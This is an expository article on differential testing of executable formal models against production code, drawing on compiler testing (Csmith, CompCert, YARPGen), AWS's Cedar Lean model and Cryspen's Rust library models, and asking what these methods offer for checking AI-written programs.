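# Testing a formal model against running code: what compiler validation offers for programs written by AI

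## Formal models, running code and what their agreement can show

A formal model of a program is a simplified version of it written in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, which is software for writing mathematical definitions and checking proofs about them. People can prove theorems about the model, and a theorem can hold for every input. The program that people run is usually separate code, in a language such as C or Java, and the theorem applies to it only as far as it behaves like the model. One way to check this is differential testing, in which a tester runs both on the same inputs and treats each disagreement as a sign of a fault in one of them. People who test compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, have refined this method since the 1990s. It is a natural candidate for checking code written by AI systems, though such code lacks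 several features that make compilers easy to test this way.

### The two gaps

What people want from a program, its specification and its implementation are three different things. What people want may exist only in their heads or in a page of English. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do, either as a condition on inputs and outputs or as a model that computes the answer. The implementation is the code that somebody ships and runs.

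A specification can fail to capture what people wanted, and an implementation can behave differently from its specification. A proof about a model rules out neither problem, because the theorem and the model are both inside the proof assistant, while what people wanted and the shipped code are outside it.

Utting, Webb and Hayes (2022), in *Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations (Experience Paper)*, describe the gap between a formal model and the code it represents. They work on GraalVM, a widely used compiler for Java and other languages. In Isabelle, they modelled the compiler's internal representation of programs and some of its optimisations, so that they could prove that the optimisations preserve a program's meaning. The compiler itself is many thousands of lines of Java. Its internal representation had no formal definition to copy, and the conditions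 under which a single optimisation is safe can be scattered over hundreds of lines in several files. Whoever writes the model therefore has to infer from the code what it does, and may get it wrong. Utting and his co-authors call this connection between model and code "a possible weak link" in any formal verification.

In a discussion about Lean in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020), the mathematician Reid Barton remarked that one might prove something about a program that is not true when one runs it. Barton added that such a mismatch will not lead to a proof of a false statement in the logic itself. The mismatch therefore does not undermine mathematical proofs, but the proof checker also gives no warning of it to people relying on the program.

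### Equivalence, and one awkward division

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they give the same observable result on every permitted input. Let M be the model, I the implementation and P the set of permitted inputs. The two rarely share a data format, so let t translate an input from the model's format into the code's, and let u translate the code's result back. The claim is then:

for every x in P, M(x) = u(I(t(x)))

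The set P and the two translations are easy to overlook, but a mistake in any of them can produce a disagreement when the programs are correct or hide one when they are faulty.

Signed 32-bit integers range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Dividing the smallest by −1 should give 2,147,483,648, which is too large to fit, and this is the only division that overflows. Java returns −2,147,483,648, but an early version of the GraalVM model used Isabelle's unbounded integers and so gave the positive number. Utting and colleagues found the discrepancy by testing. Otherwise, they could have proved in the model that dividing one negative number by another never gives a negative result, which is false in Java.

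The Java language specification says that dividing the minimum integer by -1 gives the dividend and throws no exception. Some implementations got this wrong. OpenJDK's bug report *jvm abort on integer division overflow on Solaris x86* (January 1997) records that Java aborted instead. A second report, *error of division of min integer by -1* (October 1997), describes a Java compiler that wrongly reported a division by zero, although the same test passed on Windows NT. Both reporters quoted the specification to show that the implementation was at fault.

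In C, dividing the same pair of numbers causes signed overflow, which is undefined behaviour. The language standard prescribes no result, so two correct compilers may differ. On the i386 family of processors, according to GNU's *Signed Integer Division and Integer Overflow*, this division raises a signal that by default ends the program. A tester therefore has to leave the pair out of P when the implementation is in C, though it belongs there when the implementation is in Java.

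Lean, a proof assistant, had a version of this bug until recently. The Lean Language Reference's *Fixed-Precision Integers* explains that Lean's 32-bit integers are wrappers around strings of bits in proofs, while compiled code uses a more efficient representation. If the quotient of a division does not fit in 32 bits, the result wraps around in proofs, but compiled code could crash on x86-64 processors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.27.0* (2026) lists this crash among the bugs fixed in that January's release. The Lean contributor who submitted the fix, kim-em (2025), traced the crash to the x86-64 division instruction, which stops with an error in this case, while the corresponding ARM64 instruction wraps. The same program, with the same theorems about it, could therefore fail on one machine and run correctly on another.

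### What a test can settle

If the translations are right, a single disagreement on a permitted input refutes the equivalence formula. Agreement is weaker evidence because the formula covers every x in P, while a test run covers only some of them. Testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, as Dijkstra (1970) famously wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming*.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If the set of inputs is finite, testing all of them amounts to a proof. 8-bit division has 65,536 pairs of inputs, which a laptop can test in a moment. 32-bit division has 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 18 billion billion, which would take more than five hundred years to test at a billion per second, and most programs take inputs far larger than two numbers.

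The example also shows that a large number of passed tests may be weak evidence. Exactly one of those 2⁶⁴ pairs overflows. A tester who drew a billion pairs uniformly at random would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting it, and would almost certainly report a billion agreements between Java and the faulty model. Utting and colleagues hit it with a few dozen tests because they chose values at the edges of the range and around zero. Their agreements on the other pairs are fairly good evidence of equivalence, since arithmetic errors tend to occur at such values, but they don't prove it.

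### A second program as the judge

A test needs an oracle, which is some way of deciding whether a result is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the lack of an automatic oracle as a bottleneck, because a person must then judge whether each observed behaviour is correct. This is impractical with a million random inputs.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) offered a way around this. McKeeman, who had been testing C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, gave the same randomly generated program to several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If the results differ, or if one compiler crashes or never finishes, the tester may have found a bug. Most comparisons turn up nothing, but this hardly matters because they take only computer time. McKeeman likened the method to particle physics, where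 researchers look through millions of dull events for the few interesting ones.

Random testing can also find some bugs without a second program. In the usual form of fuzzing, the tester runs one program on random inputs and waits for a crash. This needs no oracle, since a crash is never the right answer, but it misses bugs that let a program run to the end and print a wrong number. McKeeman's list of bugs has plenty of both kinds. One compiler crashed on the constant `1E1000`, which fuzzing would have caught. Another treated the condition in `if (1.1)` as false, though in C any number other than zero counts as true, and yet another ignored the instruction to add one to `n` in `(++n,0) ? --n : 1`. The last two bugs are miscompilations, in which the compiler silently produces code that does something the source program does not allow. A tester can find them by comparing the output with an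 expected answer, which in differential testing comes from the second program. In the division example, waiting for a crash could have exposed Lean's bug but not the wrong sign in the early GraalVM model.

An expected answer can still be wrong, however. Most of the bugs found at DIGITAL were in the compilers McKeeman had brought in for comparison, not in DIGITAL's own. And if both programs make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. How useful a second program is as a check depends a good deal on whether its errors are likely to differ from the first program's.

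The second program can be an older version of the first instead of a rival product. McKeeman also proposed comparing a new compiler with the one it was to replace, and *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google running two versions of the same program on the same input. The second program can also be a much simpler one written for the purpose. *An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report from Xerox PARC, recommended comparing a program with a simple simulation of it on random sequences of operations. The report describes the results as about as free of bugs as formal verification would have made them, though this is a personal impression, not a measurement. A formal model can serve as the simulation if it is executable, meaning that one can run it as well as prove things about it.

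### When more than one answer is right

An executable model gives one output for each input, whereas a specification written as a condition may allow many. Suppose the task is to sort a list of people by surname. The condition is that the output contains the same people, with surnames in alphabetical order, so if two people are called Smith, either may come first. An executable model has to put one of them first, and an implementation that puts the other first still meets the condition, even though its output differs from the model's.

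Compiler researchers had to deal with this early, because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, sets out the options in symbols. Write S ⇓ B to mean that the source program S can run with observable behaviour B, and C ⇓ B for the compiled program C. The strictest requirement is that the two have exactly the same behaviours:

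for every B, S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B

Leroy considers this too strong to be usable. A compiler may settle on one of several permitted evaluation orders, and then C has fewer behaviours than S. It may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, after which C no longer fails where S did. The looser requirement is that if S can never go wrong, then

for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B

In words, the compiled program does only what the source program was allowed to do. If both languages are deterministic, so that each program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, checking this means comparing two results, as in the formula for model and code.

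When the specification is a condition, a check on the result replaces the equation: for every x in P, Spec(x, u(I(t(x)))) holds. The tester then doesn't need a second answer to compare with the result. But it is easy to leave a condition incomplete, and some wrong results can then pass. For example, a program that wrongly returns an empty list still satisfies "The surnames are in alphabetical order". An executable model avoids this particular problem, but the tester must then sort out disagreements in which neither the model nor the code is wrong.

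### Why compilers are a favourable case

Researchers have checked compilers in two main ways. One is to test compilers against each other, as McKeeman did. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) later did this on a larger scale with Csmith, which generates random C programs. The other is to prove a compiler correct. According to Leroy, the first such proof appeared in 1967, for a compiler that handled only arithmetic expressions, and a machine checked it in 1972. Leroy's own CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C, has a proof in Coq. A variant of this approach, called translation validation, leaves the compiler unproved and checks the output of each run. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so such a checker must sometimes reject correct code.

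Both lines owe some of their success to the subject. Compilers have several advantages that a program written by an AI system to somebody's order may lack:

- There is a written standard. When two C compilers disagree, the testers can usually look up which is right. An AI-written program often starts from a request in ordinary language and perhaps a few tests, and a disagreement may turn on something the request never mentioned.
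- Several teams have written compilers for the same language independently. A new program typically has no counterpart. If the AI system changed an existing program, the old version can serve for whatever was supposed to stay the same. Asking the same system for a second version is cheap, but both versions may rest on the same misreading of the request.
- Testers can generate inputs mechanically, because a grammar describes what a C program looks like. Many AI-written programs do have this advantage, for example those that take numbers or records in a fixed format. It is harder for a program that depends on a database, a network and what users click on.
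- Correctness is short to state. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification": the generated code should behave as the source program prescribes. For a payroll system, a full statement of the rules could be as long as the code.
- The results are easy to compare. Yang and colleagues rely on compilers being deterministic and on test programs that print a single number at the end. A program whose output includes the time of day or a paragraph of free text needs more preparation.

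McKeeman adds the practical condition that the software should already be in decent shape, because developers with a long list of known bugs do not welcome a tool that finds more. New code from an AI system may or may not meet this condition.

For AI-written code, the most serious of these seem to be the lack of a second implementation to compare it with and the lack of a standard for deciding which result is right. An executable formal model can make up for both, if somebody can write one that is simpler than the code and doesn't repeat the code's mistakes.

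## Writing a model that runs and connecting it to the code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has written such a model for Cedar, an open-source language in which developers state who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure, including the bugs it missed. AWS wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved theorems about it, and separately wrote the Rust program that customers use. The team compares the model and the program every day on random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues call this verification-guided development.

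### What Cedar has to get right

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. This one lets people do anything they like with what they own:

`permit(principal, action, resource) when { resource.owner == principal };`

The principal is whoever makes the request. An application sends each request to Cedar, together with data about the people and resources involved, and Cedar's authorizer returns Allow or Deny. It returns Allow if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. The authorizer determines which policies apply by calling an evaluator, which works out the value of each condition.

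Sometimes a condition cannot be evaluated, for example because somebody typed `pwner` instead of `owner`. The authorizer then ignores the whole policy. That is safe for a permit policy, but ignoring a forbid policy may allow access that the policy should have blocked. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks policies in advance against a schema. The schema describes the types of people and resources in the application and their attributes.

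### The model and the theorems about it

The model of the authorizer is a few lines of Lean that closely follow the rule above. It collects the forbid and permit policies that apply, and returns Allow only if there is at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. The team wanted a model that people can read, since only a person can judge whether it matches what Cedar's designers intended. They also wanted it to cover as much of the language as possible, so that the theorems would apply to Cedar itself rather than a simplified version.

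Disselkoen and colleagues give these sizes, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The parser, which turns the text of a policy into a data structure, has no model. Excluding the parser, the Rust code has 11,579 lines, about seven times as many as the 1,673 lines of the Lean model. The Rust code is longer partly because it contains optimisations and code for helpful error messages, which the model does not need.

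The team proved the following about the model:

- If any forbid policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- The authorizer allows a request only if some permit policy applies.
- The order of the policies makes no difference to the decision, and neither do duplicates.
- To save time, Cedar can look only at the policies that its index selects for a request, and the decision stays the same.
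- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it on requests that fit the schema never causes a type error, such as asking whether one user is less than another.
- Every function in the model eventually stops.

Most of the proof is about the validator. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that this part took 18 person-days, while the proof that forbid policies override permit policies is only a few steps long.

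Proofs catch mistakes that a comparison of model and code can miss. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* gives the example of a faulty authorizer that returns Deny if a forbid policy applies and Allow otherwise. Forbid policies correctly override permit policies in this version, but it also allows requests that no policy permits. If the Rust code had the same flaw, the model and the code would agree on every input, but an attempt to prove that a permit policy applies to every allowed request would fail immediately.

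In the real model, the team found four bugs in the validator while attempting proofs. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean normally accepts a function that calls itself only if there is a proof that the calls end, and the team found this bug while constructing that proof. Lean's standard sets and maps did not meet this requirement when the team nested Cedar values inside them, so the team had to write its own, which account for the first row of the table.

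### Running the two side by side

The team connects the theorems to the Rust code with a harness that feeds the model and the Rust code the same input and compares the results. Each input consists of policies, data about people and resources, and a request.

A model used in this way has to be fast as well as readable. Lean can compile the model to native machine code, and Disselkoen and colleagues report a median of 6 microseconds for the model's authorizer and 10 for the Rust one. AWS gives averages per test of 5 microseconds for the model and 7 for the Rust code. The team wrote its first model in Dafny, another programming language with built-in proof checking, and AWS names Lean's speed as one reason for switching.

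The team tests each property on random inputs for six hours a day, using four virtual processors. Disselkoen and colleagues had no particular reason for choosing six hours, except that the inputs reach little or no new code by the end of a run. Two AWS speakers, Lean's chief architect de Moura (2026) in *Lean* and Pant (2026) in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, say the team now runs about 100 million comparisons a night. This figure is best treated as rough, because Amazon Science gave the same one for six-hour runs of the old Dafny model, soon after Cedar's public release in 2023. The Cedar maintainer Käldström (2026), in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, says a nightly run takes about 12 hours.

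At 5 and 7 microseconds per test, running both programs 100 million times takes only about 20 minutes. Most of the overnight run must therefore be spent on other work, presumably producing the inputs and passing them between the two languages. A faster model would not help much at this point.

The team keeps a reduced set of the random inputs and reruns it whenever a developer changes the code. These saved inputs caught several bugs in prototypes of new features before the nightly run. According to Käldström, they also made it feasible to write a second production version of the authorizer, in Go.

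This comparison is useful only while the model is kept up to date with the code. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date, and Käldström adds that a new feature needs all three before it can leave experimental status. *Cedar* (2024), the paper on the language itself, credits the automated tests with forcing the team to maintain the model, since changing only the Rust code soon makes the two disagree.

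### Inputs that belong together

Suppose a generator, the program that produces the test inputs, creates the policy about owners above. Separately, it creates data in which resources have a colour and a size but no owner, and a request about a resource that isn't in the data. The model and the code will both fail to find an owner, ignore the policy and answer Deny. They agree, but the tester learns nothing about how either compares an owner with a principal. Nearly all inputs whose parts are generated randomly and independently have this result, so they repeatedly test error handling and little else.

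The Cedar team therefore generates the parts in order, each to fit the ones before:

1. The generator invents a schema. It might state that lists have an owner and that owners are users.
2. It invents data that fits the schema, such as a user Alice who owns a list.
3. It writes policies and requests that refer to this data and respect its types. A policy may compare the list's owner with the principal, and the request may come from Alice.

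Such a generator is type-directed, which means that at each step it chooses only expressions whose type fits. Disselkoen and colleagues took the idea from Pałka and colleagues, who used it in 2011 to test an optimising compiler. Generating random C programs, as Csmith does, requires similar care.

Policies that respect all the types have the opposite weakness, because they rarely cause errors and so leave the error handling untested. The team added a second generator, whose policies refer to things that exist but may contain nonsensical conditions. The team hoped this generator would be enough on its own. The testing tool is coverage-guided, so it records which parts of the program each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new ones, which should have moved the policies towards sensible conditions. But the type-directed generator still produced more complicated policies and found bugs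 faster, so the team kept both.

In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions the type-directed generator wrote were simply `true` or `false`, which left the evaluator almost nothing to do. Line coverage did not reveal this problem, because a policy generator could reach every line of the code even when many of its inputs got no further than the error handling. The team then wrote another generator, which produces expressions of all types and not only conditions. Of its true-or-false expressions, 9.7% are bare literals. Many of the others compare strings, which tests error-prone code such as the handling of special characters.

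### The bugs it found

By 2024, random testing had found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the model with the code. The other 11 came from property-based testing, in which the tester states a property that should hold for every input and checks it on random inputs. This method needs no model, so the team could use it on the parser too.

| What the team tested | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Model and code give the same authorization decision | 6 |
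| Model and code give the same validation result | 4 |
| Printing a policy as text and parsing it gives the same policy back | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| Policies that the validator accepts cause no type errors | 3 |
| The parser survives random bytes | 0 |

In a typical parser bug, the code left out brackets that some negations need when it printed a policy, so the printed text differed in meaning from the original. The formatter sometimes deleted comments. The team found the three bugs in the row about type errors before it had finished proving the same property for the model. Testing a conjecture on the code first is an easy way to avoid spending days trying to prove something false.

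Disselkoen and colleagues clearly attribute only two of the ten disagreements to faults in the Rust code. In one of these, the validator rejected policies that it should have accepted. They clearly attribute a third to the model, which rejected `::`, the standard abbreviation for the all-zero internet address. For the remaining seven, they record only that the model and the code differed. Two of those seven were mismatched names, such as `lt` on one side and `lessThan` on the other, which a reader of both programs could have spotted.

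Some of the differences exposed questions that nobody had settled. An early, unreleased version of Cedar had a function for the size of a string, and the model and the code measured size differently. Size could be counted in bytes, code points (the numbered characters of the Unicode standard) or graphemes (what a reader sees as one character). An é typed as an e followed by a combining accent has three bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, two code points and one grapheme, and all three counts are correct. The team decided that the function would confuse users more than help them, and removed it.

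The Rust code and the model also differed on IP addresses in which a number starts with zero. The Rust code accepted octal (base 8) numbers, and the model did not. Some programs read 010 as ten and others as eight, so a policy meant to admit requests from one address could admit them from another. At least one of the bugs in this area came from an outside package for reading addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own code.

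An early summary, *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, describes the model as defining "the ground truth". That is a reasonable rule for developers deciding which program to change. But they can rely on the model partly because they compared it with the code and corrected it.

### The bugs it missed

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing did not find. They fall into three equal groups by cause.

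Three were in functions that the team had not connected to any test, such as one that fills in the blanks in a policy template. Another three involved malformed text. The generators build a policy as a data structure and then print it, so the text is always well formed. The team also fed the parser random bytes, but these presumably look so little like a policy that the parser rejects them immediately. Neither method is likely to produce a policy with just one misplaced symbol.

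The last three bugs are more worrying because the team was testing the affected functions every day and never generated an input that exposed them. The Rust evaluator had a mistake in `in`, the operation that checks whether a person or resource belongs to a group. It also accepted text that was not a valid decimal number. The validator could run forever, which the team discovered only through the termination proof in Lean. Disselkoen and colleagues considered a randomly generated input extremely unlikely to trigger this bug.

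Random testing might have found six of the nine if the team had tested more functions and generated malformed inputs. Running the same tests for longer would probably have done little to find them. A proof was the better tool for the endless loop because it covers rare inputs as well as common ones. But a proof about the model wouldn't have found the mistake in `in`, because that mistake was in the Rust code.

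### Where the model comes from

The Cedar team wrote the model and the code separately, by hand. A team can also use a tool to translate existing code into a model, or write the model first and generate the code from it. The choice affects which mistakes the team can find by comparing the model with the code.

The main advantage of a **model written by hand from the requirements** is that it can contradict the code. In *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library* (2025), Bhargavan, Buyse and Mishra of Cryspen, a company that develops verification tools, modelled functions in Rust's core library that give programmers access to special processor instructions. One instruction treats a 256-bit value as two halves of 16 bytes each and shifts each half to the right by a given number of bytes, filling up with zeros. According to Intel's documentation, a shift of 16 or more leaves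 only zeros. Bhargavan and colleagues wrote a short model from this documentation and tested the library against it on 100 random values for each shift distance. The tests passed for shifts up to 15 and failed beyond that. The library used only the remainder after dividing the distance by 16, so it treated a shift of 16 as a shift of 0 and left the value unchanged. The Rust developers quickly accepted the bug report and the fix.

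In total, Bhargavan and colleagues modelled 384 functions for Intel-type processors and 181 for Arm processors, and found bugs in two library functions. Often, though, tests failed because they had misread the processor manual when writing the model. This is a usual drawback of writing a model independently, because the model can contain mistakes of its own. The team must also update the model whenever the intended behaviour changes, and only tests connect it to the code. A handwritten model may still not be independent of the code, for example if the same people write both or if they write the model by reading the code.

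A **model extracted from the code** avoids most of this work. Cryspen's *Core-models* explains that the company's tool for Rust, hax, now uses a translator called Aeneas to turn Rust functions into Lean functions. Programmers can write conditions next to a Rust function, stating what must be true of its input and what must then be true of its result. hax turns these into a Lean theorem with the proof left blank. If the code changes, the developers run the translation again, and a difference from the stored output shows that the old model was out of date. Apart from errors in the translation, the model does what the code does, so a proof about the model is much closer to a proof about the program.

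For the same reason, the extracted model inherits every misunderstanding in the code. If somebody had extracted a model of the faulty shift function, it too would have left the value unchanged at 16, and a comparison would have shown no difference. Such a comparison tests the translator and can't show whether the programmer understood the task. A mistake of this kind comes to light only if somebody takes a condition from outside the code, for example from Intel's manual, and fails to prove that the code meets it. Bhargavan and colleagues therefore recommend writing a new model to check the library itself. They consider an extracted model useful for analysing other programs that call the library, because that analysis depends on what the library actually does.

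The same applies to code that an AI system wrote from someone's request. An extracted model can help a reviewer find out what the code does and prove things about it, but it contains no information about the request beyond what the AI system understood.

Extraction was not a realistic option for Cedar in any case. Disselkoen and colleagues judged in 2024 that tools for verifying Rust directly could not handle much of the standard library and accepted only certain styles of code. They also expected an extracted model to be harder to read than one written in Lean, because Rust programs deal with many low-level details. The tools have improved since then, but an extracted model would probably still be harder to read, because a faithful translation of 11,579 lines of code would be long.

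**Code can also be generated from the model.** Another AWS team did this for the engine that decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 AWS services, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the team replaced the old engine, which was written in Java and hard to change safely. They wrote a simple specification and a fast implementation, both in Dafny, and proved that the two always give the same result. A compiler then translated the implementation into Java. Chakarov and colleagues conclude that their method gives more assurance than Cedar's that the code matches the specification, because Cedar relies on tests instead of a proof. The new engine went into service in 2024 and is about three times as fast as the old one.

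The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into specification, proofs and implementation, another third into compilation, and the rest into testing and validation. The standard Dafny compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, and the engineers responsible for the engine wanted to review the generated code. So the team wrote its own compiler for a subset of Dafny, and the guarantee now depends on that compiler being correct. The team checked it by running random programs through both compilers and comparing the results, which exposed several bugs in the new one.

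The Cedar team decided against generating its production code from Lean. Few programmers know Lean, and it lacks many libraries that mainstream languages have. Lean also compiles to C, so anyone debugging a production failure might have to step through generated C. Because C does not protect against memory errors, a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

Generated code also reproduces any mistake in the specification. Chakarov and colleagues were unusually well placed to find these mistakes, because customers relied on the old engine and the new one had to behave the same way. Early tests on artificial inputs revealed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine. Later, the team ran both engines on live requests, using only the old one's answers, and found seven more differences. They traced all seven to the specification and none to the proofs or tools. In one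 case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the proofs simple, reasoning that they could not matter in a worldwide system where a new policy takes seconds to spread. The old engine used milliseconds, so some decisions differed. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live requests. A team that builds something new has no old engine to compare against, so such mistakes may stay in its specification for much longer.

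### Models of other people's code

Nearly every program calls library functions that its authors did not write. If a Rust function calls the library's length function on a list, a translator can produce a Lean function that makes the same call, but somebody still has to define in Lean what the length function does. These definitions belong to the trusted base, the parts that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. If they are wrong, the theorems describe a program whose library behaves differently from the real one. Chakarov and colleagues needed 1,557 lines of such definitions for the Java library, and Dafny accepts them without proof.

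Cryspen says that translating Rust's core library is impractical because the library is large, highly optimised and full of features that translators don't support. Even a successful translation would be too complicated for convenient proofs. Until about a year ago, Cryspen therefore wrote its library definitions by hand in the language of each proof tool, which meant repeating the work for each one. It was also hard to get all the special cases right, even for ordinary arithmetic on numbers of limited size.

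Cryspen now writes simplified versions of the library functions in Rust and lets hax translate those. The advantage is that the simplified version and the real function are both Rust code, so that one can run them against each other. Let f be the real function, g its simplified version and j a translation from the library's data format into the simplified one. A test generates random values of x and checks that

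j(f(x)) = g(j(x))

This is also differential testing, with the real library as the oracle. Here the model should match the library's behavior, including its mistakes, because the aim is to predict what programs that call the library will do.

Two further checks guard against weak tests. Cryspen requires the tests to reach every line of the simplified versions, with a few justified exceptions. Once a week, it also runs a tool that makes mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate faults, and reports those that pass every test. This drew attention to functions such as `min` and `max`. Two records can count as equal for sorting but differ in other ways, like two people called Smith. It then matters which one `min` returns, and a tester can easily forget to check this.

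Testing in Rust cannot reveal bugs in the translator or mistakes in the small set of basic definitions, for things like integers and strings, that still has to be written by hand for each proof tool. Cryspen therefore also translates calls to the real library with known results into Lean and checks that they give the same results there. So far it does this only for Lean, and it does not measure how much of the library these tests cover.

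The models cover 35 of the core library's 55 modules, and about 20% of the items in those modules. Cryspen expects AI agents to extend them successfully because the tests are in place and each function has a real counterpart to match. It has not yet evaluated how well the tests prevent errors that would make a proof misleading.

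## Generating inputs that reach the differences

Even daily testing missed three of Cedar's bugs because the generators never produced the inputs that would trigger them. Compiler testers have the same problem with much larger inputs, since each input is a whole program. Yang and colleagues trace random testing of compilers back to at least 1962, when a tester placed random values in COBOL programs. The methods developed since then also work on other software, but each requires some preparation. An ordinary program that prices hotel stays from the dates, the number of guests and perhaps a discount code can serve as an example.

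### Random programs with a single meaning

Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to write C programs that have exactly one correct output. This is difficult because the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 for which a compiler may choose among several options. Slides from the compiler project LLVM (2022) show a program that sets `x` to 1 and then computes `x++ + ++x`. Both compilers in the example are behaving correctly, although the program prints 5 when compiled with Intel's compiler and 4 with LLVM's C++ compiler.

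A single compiler can legitimately give the same program different behaviour at different optimisation settings. *CSMITHEDGE* (Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson) gives the example of a function that prints a warning if `x*x < 0`. If `x` is a million, the square does not fit into 32 bits, and on ordinary processors it wraps around to a negative number. Programs compiled with GCC or LLVM, two widely used compilers, print the warning when optimisation is off. With optimisation on, both compilers assume that signed arithmetic never overflows, so that a square cannot be negative, and delete the test. A tester who included such programs would find many differences that are not compiler bugs.

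Csmith avoids them by checking each piece of a program as it writes it:

1. It picks a construct that C's grammar allows at this point, such as a loop or an assignment. A table of probabilities guides the choice, and a filter rejects constructs that make no sense here.
2. It picks the variables, functions and types that the construct needs, or invents new ones.
3. It fills in the parts of the construct in the same way.
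4. It updates its record of what each pointer may point to and checks whether the new piece is safe. If not, it discards the piece and tries again.
5. At the end, it adds code that combines the final values of the global variables into one number and prints it.

Some dangers depend on values that are not yet known when the program is generated, so Csmith wraps risky arithmetic in small functions. Instead of dividing `a` by `b` directly, the program calls a function that returns `a` if `b` is zero and the quotient otherwise.

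In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. GCC's developers classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. The programs that exposed the most crashes were long, at about 81 kilobytes, probably because more features can interact in a long program.

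One of the eleven was CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof. Version 1.6 compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to code that returned 0, though the answer is always 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which processes the source code before the verified part runs. Two other bugs produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the PowerPC set no limit on this number because CompCert's developers relied on the assembler, which runs next, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so this fault was not silent. After the developers extended the proof to more of the front end, about six CPU-years of testing found no miscompilation in the development version. The faults were all outside the proof or in its assumptions about the machine, which is where someone testing a verified program should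 look first.

To copy Csmith's approach, a tester needs a precise statement of which inputs are permitted. For the hotel program, departure must come after arrival and the number of guests must be positive. If the request does not specify how the program should handle bookings that break these rules, somebody has to decide, or the generator has to leave them out. Defining the permitted inputs is usually much easier than for C, because most programs have far fewer such rules.

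### What the restriction costs

Safe programs all look somewhat alike, so they may leave parts of a compiler untested. For example, some optimisations apply only to plain arithmetic and may never run if a check surrounds every operation. Even-Mendoza and colleagues describe compilers as becoming "immune" to a generator after long use. In July 2019 John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight and found nothing. *FunFuzz* (2026) says that Csmith struggles to find new defects in the latest versions of GCC and LLVM's C compiler, Clang. But other generators kept finding bugs in compilers where Csmith had stopped finding them, so its lack of results was largely due to the kinds of programs it generates.

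CsmithEdge, which Even-Mendoza and colleagues built on top of Csmith, relaxes some of the safety rules at random and removes unnecessary arithmetic checks. A Csmith program takes no input, so it always runs the same way, and a single run is enough to identify the checks that made no difference. Some of the resulting programs have undefined behaviour, and existing detection tools filter these out. To save time, CsmithEdge can run the detectors only on programs for which the compilers disagree.

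In this mode it tested about 215 programs an hour, compared with 346 for Csmith. It found seven new miscompilations in recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler, while intensive testing with Csmith found none. For an ordinary program, this approach requires a check that recognises forbidden inputs, which is often easier to write than a generator that never produces one. The hotel tester can generate dates freely and discard any disagreement where the departure date is before the arrival date.

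### Inputs whose answer the generator knows

YARPGen avoids undefined behaviour without Csmith's run-time checks. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, explain that it tracks the actual value of every variable while it writes the program. If the next operation would be undefined for those values, it substitutes a similar one that is safe, such as a multiplication for a division by zero. Livinskii and colleagues tested these substitutions on all 4-bit values and proved some of them correct for 32 and 64 bits.

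YARPGen tracks every value, so it can compute what the finished program should print, and the tester needs no second compiler. The first version did not use this expected output because it would have made bugs harder to report. Testers first run a tool that cuts the failing program down to a few lines, and nearly every cut would change the expected output. Livinskii and colleagues therefore compared compilers with each other, and reported more than 220 bugs.

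*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2023) describes a later version that supports both methods. It found 122 bugs, 12 of them in the compiler for ISPC, an Intel language for parallel computing that has only one compiler. One bug affected this compiler in every mode, so comparing modes could not have revealed it, but checking the output against the predicted answer did.

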